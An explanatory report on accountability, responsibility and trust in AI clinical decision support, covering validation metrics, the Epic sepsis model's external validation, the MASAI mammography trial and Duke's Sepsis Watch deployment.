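# Accountable use of AI decision support in professional teams

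## What AI decision support is, and what it means to answer for a decision

AI decision support is software that scores, flags or recommends while a named professional keeps the authority to decide. Hospitals use it to find abnormalities on scans and to rank patients by risk. Law firms, courts and public agencies use it for tasks such as legal research, bail decisions and the screening of child-welfare reports. In each setting, a person signs the result and may later have to defend it, often without knowing how the software produced its output.

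Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a malpractice case invented by researchers from Penn State, Brown University and Seton Hall University for an experiment they published in March 2026. A patient has a CT scan of the head, and an AI system flags it as abnormal. The radiologist examines the images, sees no bleeding and reports none. The patient does have a bleed and suffers irreversible brain damage.

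The radiologist owes the most obvious explanation. A decision that departs from the tool's recommendation is an *override*, and the patient's family, the hospital and perhaps a court will ask what in the images outweighed the flag. The *developer*, the organisation that builds or sells the tool, also has to explain matters such as how often the tool flags healthy scans. A radiologist who has dismissed thirty false alarms that week has a reason for doubt that people won't see if they look back only at the one correct flag. The hospital, as the *adopting organisation* that put the tool into use, has to explain whether it did any *local validation*, which means testing the tool on its own patients' scans before and during use. It also has to explain whether the testing included a *silent period*, when the tool ran on live cases but its output affected no decisions.

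Agreeing with the tool would have been right here, but agreeing can also be a mistake. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, including when it is wrong. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026), describes two resulting errors: following incorrect advice, and failing to act because no prompt came. A radiologist who sees a flag has to guard against both automation bias and a mistaken override, without knowing beforehand which is the risk in that case.

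Sometimes no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame, which philosophers call a *responsibility gap*. In other cases, a human operator serves as a *moral crumple zone*, taking the blame for a failure they had little control over.

### The tools, and where support ends

A risk score uses facts about a patient, such as weight, smoking history and blood pressure, to estimate the chance of a heart attack or similar event. An image reader marks suspicious areas on a scan. Image readers dominate the regulated market, with radiology accounting for 76% of the 1,614 entries on the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices as of September 2026 (IntuitionLabs, *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List*, 2026). A language model writes text, such as a summary of what current research recommends. An agent works through several steps by itself, such as gathering results, weighing options and proposing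 a test order.

The AI uses that doctors report are quite different from those on the device list. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of responding US physicians had adopted at least one use of AI in their practice. (The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes those who were unsure which tools their practice offers.) The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. A doctor who acts on a summary has still taken advice about what matters and what to leave out, even though a summary looks more harmless than a diagnosis.

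Support becomes automation when the software's output takes effect without a professional's decision. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) sorts medical agents into three levels of autonomy. An "assisted" agent answers queries or fills in a draft report, and a clinician confirms everything. A "cooperative" agent breaks up the task and calls other tools by itself, but a clinician reviews the output before anyone acts on it and can override it. A "fully autonomous" agent runs the whole workflow, from checking the image to scheduling the follow-up, and brings in a human only for exceptions. Only assisted and cooperative agents are decision support.

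The FDA uses a related test to decide which decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. Exempt software may inform or influence a professional's judgement but may not replace or direct it, and the professional must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently. Software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk can be exempt, but software that predicts an event within the next 24 hours cannot, because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. The test does not separate decision support from automation, however. Software that analyses medical images is a device however carefully a radiologist reviews its output, so the tool in the CT case is both decision support and a regulated device.

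Who decides in practice depends on more than a system's label. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) points out that a system's interface, the way it displays its confidence and its place in the workflow can all shift authority, whatever its formal description. If a radiologist has only a few seconds per scan, the hospital has automated the reading, even though the radiologist still signs the report.

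Utah openly allows automated prescription renewals. Residents can use a chatbot, Doctronic, without visiting a doctor, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). State officials waived the legal requirements that stood in the way, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The state's medical board wanted the pilot halted, Constantin (2026) reports in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*. But by October there were pilots from four companies, and two large health systems had signed on, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*. When no doctor has decided on a refill, no doctor can explain it, so questions go to the company and the state. Most healthcare "agents" have less autonomy. Participants interviewed for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) described tightly bounded assistance,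 and one said, "we don't like autonomy here."

### Accountability as a relation

People often use "accountable" as a compliment, meaning conscientious or open. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens calls this accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which one party can call another to account. A patient with a brain injury needs the mechanism, because the patient can know that the hospital is conscientious and still not know whom to ask.

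Researchers on algorithms widely use a definition of accountability that Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, developed while studying the European Union. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor must explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All of these elements must be present. A press release does not meet the definition because it gives nobody a chance to ask questions. Consulting radiologists before buying a tool may be wise, but Bovens would class it as participation because accountability concerns past conduct.

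Bovens deliberately uses "may" in the last condition, since he requires only that consequences be possible, not that anyone impose them. He counts informal consequences, such as a ruined reputation, and allows someone other than the forum to impose them. An ombudsman who can only publish findings still holds an agency to account if parliament is likely to act on those findings.

In the CT case, the radiologist answers to several forums. Colleagues may review the missed bleed at a departmental conference, a disciplinary tribunal may ask whether the reading met professional standards, and a court may ask whether the patient is owed money. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. Each forum wants different information and applies different criteria, so the same reading can satisfy one forum but not another.

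Each forum meets the reverse difficulty, the problem of many hands. The developer set the threshold for a flag, a hospital committee bought the tool, a manager fixed the order of work and the radiologist read the scan. A forum can respond by pursuing the organisation as a whole, starting with the person at the top, holding any member answerable for everything, or judging each individual on their own contribution. Bovens finds the last approach the fairest and notes that disciplinary tribunals use it for medical errors. With AI decision support, however, it can miss the developer's part in the decision. A medical tribunal can examine the radiologist's contribution in detail, but its authority comes from a professional code that does not bind a software company.

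Bovens's pair of actor and forum also leaves unclear where the injured person fits. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) therefore adds the public as a third party, with courts often arbitrating disputes over harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) puts the patient in the forum, because a person harmed by blameworthy action almost always has standing to demand an explanation.

### Why a log or a signature is not enough

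Engineers tend to use the word "accountability" differently. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) notes in its literature review that the technical sense refers to a system's capacity to trace and justify its outputs and to assign responsibility for them, while social scientists mean the ability of ordinary people to hold an institution responsible. A system can therefore do very well by the technical definition even if nobody has to answer to anyone for its outputs.

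*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes Decision2Care, an agent that proposes medical orders. It can choose only from a predefined set of actions, and it records the evidence available at each stage and the probability it gave to each option. A clinician can approve, modify or reject the order, and a reviewer can later retrace a missed diagnosis step by step. This record helps a forum, but somebody still has to convene the review, the people involved have to attend and answer, and the review has to be able to lead to consequences. The evaluation was retrospective, so how clinicians would use the record in practice is an open question.

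A more ordinary problem with records is that a complete log can be false because employees have changed the data. For *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 87% reported automatic record-keeping in their organisations. But 23 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade it, and one described colleagues who changed data in bulk to meet performance targets and changed it back after the audit. The respondents came from an online panel and worked in many sectors, so the figures are weak evidence about hospitals in particular.

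A signature identifies one actor. It does not record what the signer saw on the screen, how much time they had, or whether they could realistically have disagreed with the tool. It can also draw a forum's attention away from everyone who did not sign.

### Responsibility and liability

Bovens points out that many languages, including French, German and Japanese, have no exact equivalent for "accountability" as distinct from "responsibility". English speakers also blur the two. *Responsibility* is about who a task or an error properly belongs to, whether or not anyone asks them to explain it, and it comes in several kinds.

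Causal responsibility belongs to whatever contributed to the harm. The radiologist's reading did, and perhaps so did a display that made the flag easy to dismiss. Role responsibility comes with a job. The radiologist has to read the scan with care, the hospital has to choose and test its tools, and the developer has to disclose known weaknesses. Moral responsibility means deserving blame, and usually requires that the person could have known better and acted otherwise. If the hospital never passed on the tool's error rates, the radiologist still contributed to the injury and was responsible for reading the scan, but may deserve little of the blame.

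*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm. It often follows from fault, as in negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, but either can exist without the other. An employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake without having done anything wrong. A careless reading that injures nobody deserves criticism but creates no duty to compensate.

Dividing responsibility is harder than defining it, and there is no settled way to do it. The American Medical Association has proposed sharing responsibility among the developer, the hospital and the clinician. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* ties each party's accountability to what that party can know and control. Physicians in the association's survey ranked clear liability frameworks first among seven regulatory actions that would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it.

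### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust* is a belief that the tool, and the arrangement around it, is fit for the task. *Trustworthiness* is whether that belief is deserved. *Reliance* is whether a person adopts, adapts or rejects the tool's advice.

Professionals' trust in a tool often doesn't match whether they follow its advice. A radiologist may trust an AI image reader in general and still reject its flag on a scan blurred by the patient's movement. Another may doubt the tool and follow it anyway. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers behind the CT experiment, sees strong incentives to follow the tool despite doubts, because a doctor who disagrees with the AI and turns out to be wrong will have that held against them in court. A high rate of agreement with a tool is therefore poor evidence that its users trust it, and no evidence that they should.

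Research papers use "trust" to mean different things. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 86 papers on people working with AI for *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*. They warn that the word may refer to one person's reliance on the software, confidence among human teammates, or confidence in the institution that deployed it. Only 20 of the papers specified who could see the AI's output.

The European Commission's framework for "trustworthy AI" treats trustworthiness as a property that developers can build in and auditors can certify. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, object that trust is a moral relationship, in which people accept being vulnerable to others and expect honesty and respect in return. On their account, a patient trusts the doctors and institutions behind a tool, and calling the software trustworthy can obscure who has obligations to the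 patient. This objection is more persuasive for patients, who rarely choose or even see the tool, than for the radiologist, who needs to know whether the software finds bleeds and can learn that from tests.

### The sociotechnical claim and its rival

A *sociotechnical system* is a tool together with the people, routines, ranks and institutions through which it has its effects. Calling AI decision support sociotechnical means claiming that nobody can judge it, or make it safe, by examining the software alone. The same model may help in one hospital and do harm in another because the second hospital shows the model's alerts at a different moment, or because its junior doctors are afraid to contradict them.

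The CT experiment gives a small illustration. The researchers randomly assigned 282 mock jurors to one of two versions of the story, with the same software, scan and mistake in both. When the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, nearly 75% of jurors found a failure in the duty of care. When the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result, 53% did. The experiment measured opinions about a written story, so it supports the claim only as it applies to blame. It doesn't show whether reading twice would catch more bleeds.

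The rival view is that better models and better explanations would be enough. Wrong answers injure patients, so a model that makes fewer of them leaves fewer decisions to defend. If it also explains its answers, the radiologist can check the explanation and disagree for good reasons. A software update can bring an improved model to a thousand hospitals, while changes to routines or to senior doctors' habits have to be made hospital by hospital. Doctors already act on a potassium level from the laboratory without asking how the analyser works, and nobody thinks they need a theory of institutions to do so. On this view, much of the apparatus around AI compensates for immature tools and will become unnecessary as they mature.

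Defenders of the sociotechnical claim can answer that the analyser supports their view, since doctors believe its result because laboratories calibrate their machines, inspectors check the laboratories and somebody is accountable for a bad batch. Both sides can accept that accuracy matters and that hospitals have routines. They disagree about what is left to fix once the model is good. If the rival view is right, an accurate tool that gives good explanations should improve decisions wherever a hospital installs it, and clinicians should be slow to trust a tool they cannot inspect. If the sociotechnical view is right, results should vary with the workflow and the team even with the same model, and clinicians may come to trust an opaque tool when the people and procedures around it give them reason to.

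## What validation metrics show and what they leave out

Developers usually start testing a tool by running it on past cases whose outcomes they know. Each case then falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a patient who has the condition and gets a flag, and a false positive (FP) is a patient who gets a flag without having it. A false negative (FN) is a patient with the condition whom the tool misses, and a true negative (TN) is a patient without it who gets no flag. The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

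- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves alone.
- Positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alerts that are right.
- False omission rate = FN / (FN + TN), the share of unflagged patients who have the condition after all.

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often the tool is right given the patient's true condition, which nobody knows when the alert appears. A doctor needs the positive predictive value when there is an alert and the false omission rate when there isn't. Both depend on how common the condition is.

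Suppose a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 1,000 patients on a high-risk ward, where 5% have the condition, and 1,000 on a general ward, where 1% do.

| | High-risk ward (5%) | General ward (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 50 | 10 |
| Correct alerts | 40 | 8 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 95 | 99 |
| All alerts | 135 | 107 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 7% |
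| False omission rate | 1.2% | 0.2% |

Using the same model, staff on the high-risk ward check three or four alerts for each real case, while staff on the general ward check about 13. A nurse on the general ward who has learned that more than nine in ten alerts are false has good reason to doubt the next one. For half of that ward's alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, the tool would need a specificity above 99%.

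Better tools also have this problem when a condition is rare. *Machine learning in precision diabetes care and cardiovascular risk prediction* gives the example of screening a community for type 1 diabetes, which about 0.55% of people have. Even with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, most positive results would be false. Overall accuracy, the share of all patients the tool classifies correctly, does not show this problem. On the general ward, the tool classifies about 899 of the 1,000 patients correctly, but a tool that never raised an alert would classify about 990 correctly.

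Sensitivity and specificity also change with the *threshold*, the score at which the tool raises an alert. Researchers therefore often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

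AUROC measures only ranking. *Calibration* is how well the predicted risks match what happens, as *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* explains. If a software error halved every patient's estimated risk, the order of the patients and the AUROC would stay the same. But a doctor might then send home someone whose real risk was 20% because the screen showed 10%.

### Labels that experts dispute

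All of these formulas require knowing which patients have the condition. Developers call the known answers "ground truth", though these answers are often experts' opinions. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months observing how managers in a US hospital's radiology department, most of them practising radiologists, evaluated five AI tools. The developers had reported impressive results, such as an AUROC of 0.93 for a tool for detecting breast cancer on mammograms, 0.11 higher than radiologists achieved. All five tools disappointed when the hospital tried them on its own cases.

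The managers looked for reasons and began to doubt the labels. One tool estimated the maturity of a child's skeleton from an X-ray of the hand, and its developers had used the average of three radiologists' estimates as the truth. But radiologists use different reference atlases and disagree with each other and even with their own earlier readings, and no further test can settle who is right. For the mammography tool, the experts who labelled the cases had looked only at the current image, to keep the comparison with the software fair. In practice, radiologists consider it malpractice to ignore a patient's earlier images.

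The hospital's own trials had the same weakness, because they mostly compared the tools with the opinions of one or two local radiologists. A poor result could mean that the tool was wrong, that the radiologists were wrong or that they had learned a different convention. The managers decided on other grounds. They took the bone-age tool and a brain-tumour tool further because the existing methods were so unreliable. They also went ahead with a chest X-ray tool, which only moved urgent cases up the queue and left diagnosis to a radiologist. The two breast cancer tools stalled.

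Some tasks allow better labels. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) suggests using agreement among several experts, extra laboratory tests and, where available, patients' later outcomes. A biopsy can show whether a lump is cancer, but following up the patients who had no biopsy takes time and money. Checking whether experts agree takes less of both, but they may agree only because they trained in the same way.

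### The Epic sepsis model and transfer to a new site

Labels were also central to a dispute about a tool that hundreds of US hospitals use. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model to warn staff of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested the model retrospectively on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUROC was only 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Of the flagged hospitalisations, 12% involved sepsis. In 183 of them, about one in 38, the patient had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time.

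University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the discrepancy to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model also used antibiotics as a predictor. It could therefore get credit for predicting sepsis that a doctor was already treating. The Michigan team excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Team member Karandeep Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides disagreed about the definition.

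Performance also varied between hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three studies of the original model and estimated an AUROC of 0.65. The AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72 across nine hospitals in a single network.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four US health systems, just after it went live. The original model kept running, so they could compare the two on the same patients. The new version had a higher AUROC in all four systems, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. In August 2025 Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version,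 but more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

| Health system | AUROC | Patients with sepsis | Threshold that finds 60% of cases | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

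MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but alerts in Oregon were more often right because sepsis was over three times as common there. The researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the new version isn't reliable in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

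### Choosing the threshold

A hospital can't work out the right threshold from the AUROC. Michigan had to set its threshold at 14 to find 60% of its sepsis cases, while Emory could find the same share at 37. Copying the other hospital's threshold would have made Michigan miss more cases and given Emory's staff more false alarms.

The choice of threshold depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Untreated sepsis can kill, but false alarms lead to unnecessary antibiotics and take nurses away from other patients. Wong and colleagues used 60% sensitivity to compare sites. *Admission photoplethysmography-based mortality prediction in hospitalized Ugandan children* (2026) instead set its threshold to find at least 80% of the children at high risk of dying. Neither figure is a standard. A developer that supplies a default threshold makes this choice for the hospital, possibly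 without knowing how many nurses are available to respond.

### What people do with the output

An alert helps only if somebody sees it, takes it seriously and can still act usefully. The positive predictive values in the table count an alert as correct if the patient develops sepsis at any later point in the stay. That may be enough to put someone on a watch list, but a nurse who is deciding whether to call a doctor immediately needs to know whether sepsis is likely in the next few hours. When Wong and colleagues checked whether sepsis followed within four hours of each score, with scores produced every 15 minutes, the positive predictive value fell to between 2% and 4%. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) points out that many studies report only results per patient.

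Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats for eight hours, but this doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. Wong and colleagues suggest that nurses or teams check patients at the bedside to sort real cases from false ones. Those checks take time, so the same model may do less good on a short-staffed ward.

People who use an accurate model won't necessarily be as accurate as the model. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, now an old model. The model alone scored 92%, while doctors with access to it scored 76% and those without scored 74%. The difference between the two groups of doctors could easily be due to chance.

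### The ladder of evidence

Researchers can test for these problems in stages. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) sets out six:

1. Developers build the model and test it on past records.
2. Researchers test it on records from other places and later periods.
3. The hospital runs it on live cases during a silent period.
4. A small group of clinicians uses it while researchers study their behaviour and any early effects on care.
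5. A randomised trial compares care with the tool and care without it.
6. The hospital keeps monitoring it after launch.

A silent period shows whether the tool works with the data a hospital actually has, including late laboratory results and missing entries. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) reports a silent period for a chest X-ray tool in Britain's National Health Service. Radiologists could not see the output, and the team reviewed it afterwards to configure the tool and prepare the safety documents.

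Hiding the output also keeps it from affecting the labels. A visible sepsis alert may prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. Researchers often use those orders to identify sepsis, so an alert can be counted as correct partly because of the orders it prompted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, although sepsis rates at the four health systems did not change after the launch. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

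A silent trial can't show whether the tool saves time or changes decisions, because nobody is using it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) found that methods for running these trials vary and that formal guidance is missing. Melissa McCradden, who leads an international project to write such guidance, wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

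Many tools never reach the later stages of evaluation. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) examined how 20 studies had evaluated tools for emergency departments. Eight studies included a live or prospective evaluation, and seven relied only on past records.

*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, a 2024 review by Han, Acosta and colleagues, found positive main results in 70 of 86 trials. This is encouraging, but researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing trials, and the usefulness of a positive result depends on the outcome measured. In one colonoscopy trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. The trial did not measure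 whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

### What the MASAI trial adds

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested AI-supported breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the usual double reading. In the AI group, software scored every mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

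Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in a group of almost the same size screened without AI. The AI group required 44% fewer readings and had no significant increase in false positives.

Radiologists using AI could find more cancers overall and still miss dangerous ones that a second reader would have caught. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round, or within two years of the last round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group.

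Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI-supported screening. But the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial did not show that AI reduces them. It did show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, the margin the researchers had set in advance. That is still a strong result for a system that needed little more than half the readings.

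Sensitivity was 73.8% with double reading (262 / (262 + 93)) and 80.5% in the AI group (338 / (338 + 82)). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might have come to light after the two-year follow-up, and finding them early may have helped those women. Others might never have caused harm, and detecting such cancers is called overdiagnosis. The sensitivity formula counts both kinds as successes. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

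A test of the software alone couldn't have shown that one reader is enough for most mammograms, because that depends on how carefully radiologists read when they know the software's score and can see its marks. For the same reason, the result may not apply to other arrangements. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes studies in which the software is an additional reader alongside two radiologists, so both radiologists still have to read the mammograms. MASAI tested only one arrangement, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the software and how much from the way the radiologists used it.

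Kristina Lång, who led the trial, considers the new system easy to adopt because a clinic mainly has to add software to its existing IT. That may be true in Sweden, but the trade publication AJMC cautions that results could differ with less experienced radiologists, and a country where only one radiologist reads each mammogram has no second reading for the system to replace.

The software also changes. MASAI used version 1.7 of a program called Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. That is an improvement, but it also means an update can change which mammograms get a second reader.

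### How far better metrics can go

People who think a better model is enough can reply that many of these problems come from reporting the wrong numbers. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) asks for sensitivity and positive predictive value at thresholds that clinicians would use. A hospital that calculated both for the original Epic model on its own patients could have seen the problem without studying its nurses' behaviour. Local results and calibration checks can also reveal much of what goes wrong when a tool moves to a new site.

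Another measure, *net benefit*, takes the harm of false alarms into account:

Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p)

N is the number of patients, and p is the lowest risk at which a doctor would want to act. A doctor who would act at a 10% risk accepts nine false alarms to find one case, so each false alarm cancels out a ninth of a case. For the 1,000 patients on the high-risk ward, this gives 40 − 95/9, or about 29, as if the tool had found 29 cases without any false alarms. The AUROC could be identical on the general ward, but the result there is 8 − 99/9, or −3, so that ward would be better off without the tool.

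However, somebody has to choose p. If the general ward's doctors would act at a 5% risk, each false alarm cancels out only a nineteenth of a case. The result becomes 8 − 99/19, or about +3, and the tool is worth having. The formula doesn't show which doctors are right, so the hospital has to decide how much a false alarm matters and should be able to defend that decision to patients and staff.

Better metric formulas don't correct bad labels. Wong and colleagues used a definition of sepsis that requires orders for cultures and antibiotics, so it labels patients with untreated sepsis as not having sepsis. If the tool flags one of these patients, the alert counts as a false alarm.

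Metrics calculated only from a tool's output cannot measure what people do with it. Researchers can measure that by comparing patients treated with and without the tool, as MASAI did. *AI as an intervention* (2025) argues for judging clinical AI by its effect on patients, as researchers judge a treatment. But such trials are slow. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026, and by then there was a newer version of the software.

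## How clinicians came to trust a model they could not inspect

In November 2018, the emergency department at Duke University Hospital in Durham, North Carolina, began using Sepsis Watch, a system that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Its model produces a risk score without an explanation. Clinicians seem to have trusted it without being able to follow its reasoning. Nurses used it continuously throughout a six-month pilot, and in June 2019 two more Duke hospitals introduced it in their emergency departments.

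In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) attribute clinicians' trust in the model to the people and procedures around it. They belonged to the team that built and evaluated the system, so they are describing their own success.

### From a failed alert to Sepsis Watch

Duke's staff had good reason to ignore sepsis alerts. An earlier system had produced pop-ups in the electronic health record, more than 100 a day for some high-risk patients. Staff cancelled 86% of the notifications, and patient outcomes did not improve.

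A group of frontline clinicians proposed another attempt in October 2015. US hospitals must report how often they complete the SEP-1 bundle, a set of sepsis treatment steps that includes taking blood cultures and giving antibiotics. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, 2020) reports that Duke's patients often received some of these treatments, but staff often missed the follow-up steps due at three and six hours. One physician urged the team to "think beyond detection", and most of the software ended up tracking treatment. Staff who doubted the risk score could still use the rest of the system.

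The score comes from a deep-learning model, a neural network with many layers that learns patterns from past cases. The team developed it using 42,000 hospital stays at Duke. Every hour it uses each patient's medical history, vital signs, test results and treatments to estimate the risk of sepsis in the next four hours. Clinical leaders were willing to trade some interpretability for better performance, especially a higher positive predictive value. They saw little use for an explanation because the treatment is largely the same whatever the cause of the sepsis. Experts also often disagree about which patients have it.

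A nurse from the rapid response team, which helps patients who are getting worse, watched the results on a tablet. Patients with a score above 60% appeared on red cards, and those who already met the criteria for sepsis appeared on black ones. The nurse phoned the emergency physician, who decided whether to treat.

At the 60% threshold, only one alert in five was correct (a positive predictive value of 20%). If the score had been well calibrated, more than 60% of these patients would have had sepsis, so staff could not read it as a patient's actual chance of having sepsis. Sorting patients by colour made them less likely to read it that way. The team also chose the threshold to suit the nurse's workload, with a limit of four high-risk alerts an hour. In practice, about seven patients a day were at high risk, which one nurse could check, although four false alarms for every correct alert might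 be too many for a busy doctor.

The system then had a three-month silent period, during which the team fixed mismatches in the live data and clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases after a 72-hour delay. The leaders were instructed to contact the doctors in charge if they saw a patient who needed immediate help. Sepsis Watch went live at noon on 5 November, and its first user was a nurse who had helped design it.

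### Earned trust and produced trust

Staff can come to trust a tool for reasons unrelated to its quality. One way to judge a trust-building measure is to ask whether it could have lowered trust in a bad model. If so, the resulting trust is earned, unlike trust that comes from a measure that would have led staff to trust any model more.

On past records of Duke's own patients, the model consistently found more sepsis cases early than the clinical scores and machine-learning methods that other institutions used. The test could have gone badly, and the clinicians on the team would have seen a poor result. The first version to go live left out one component of the tested model. Sendak says this made little difference, but the omission made the silent period more important as a check on the version staff would use.

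Staff also received a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, modelled partly on drug labels. It listed an AUROC of 0.88 on past records and 0.94 on six months of later emergency visits. The team had written only "TBD" under prospective performance. They warned against using the model in intensive care or as a basis for diagnosis, and stated that it does not explain high scores. They also told staff to stop using the model if clinicians raised concerns or its performance got worse. These details help a doctor decide when not to trust the tool. For example, the team had trained the model only on a patient's first episode of sepsis, so a doctor could be more careful with a patient who had already had sepsis during a long stay.

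The team found that hospital leaders wanted statistics, while frontline clinicians learned more from individual patients. At staff meetings, the team presented both cases that the model had caught hours before the diagnosis and cases where it had failed. Without the failures, the presentations would have been little more than advertising, since almost any model has some impressive successes.

*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) reports interviews with seven emergency physicians and eight rapid response nurses at Duke. Several physicians said they would trust the model more if they heard about patients whose sepsis they had missed and the model had caught. That feedback alone would be one-sided. To judge the model fairly, they would also need to hear about the patients it missed and they caught.

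Two measures let outsiders check the team. First, the team registered its evaluation publicly and specified the outcomes in advance, so it could not quietly switch to more flattering ones later. It also set targets for improvement and discussed turning the system off if it missed them. Second, an external safety board of senior clinical researchers and the chief nursing officer oversaw the system's safety and effectiveness. The board could act as a forum in Bovens's sense, but it was not entirely independent, because the team had also consulted the chief nursing officer about the nurses' new role. Sendak and colleagues do not report what the board concluded.

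A governance committee of nursing, medical and IT leaders met monthly. It heard complaints from frontline staff and approved changes, such as having the rapid response nurse call the bedside nurse directly instead of going through a charge nurse. The committee also had to judge whether the app worked, which was awkward because one of its four official goals was to promote the app's use.

Duke's innovation team usually handed over its projects after 12 months. With Sepsis Watch it followed the rule "we built it, we own it" and continued to maintain the system. A monitor in the team's office displayed the app and the model's output, and during the pilot the system was available 99.34% of the time. Staff who had a problem knew whom to ask. The rule was easy to apply because Duke both developed and used the system. A hospital that buys its software would need a contract to get the same commitment.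 The work also took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting the students and trainees who took part.

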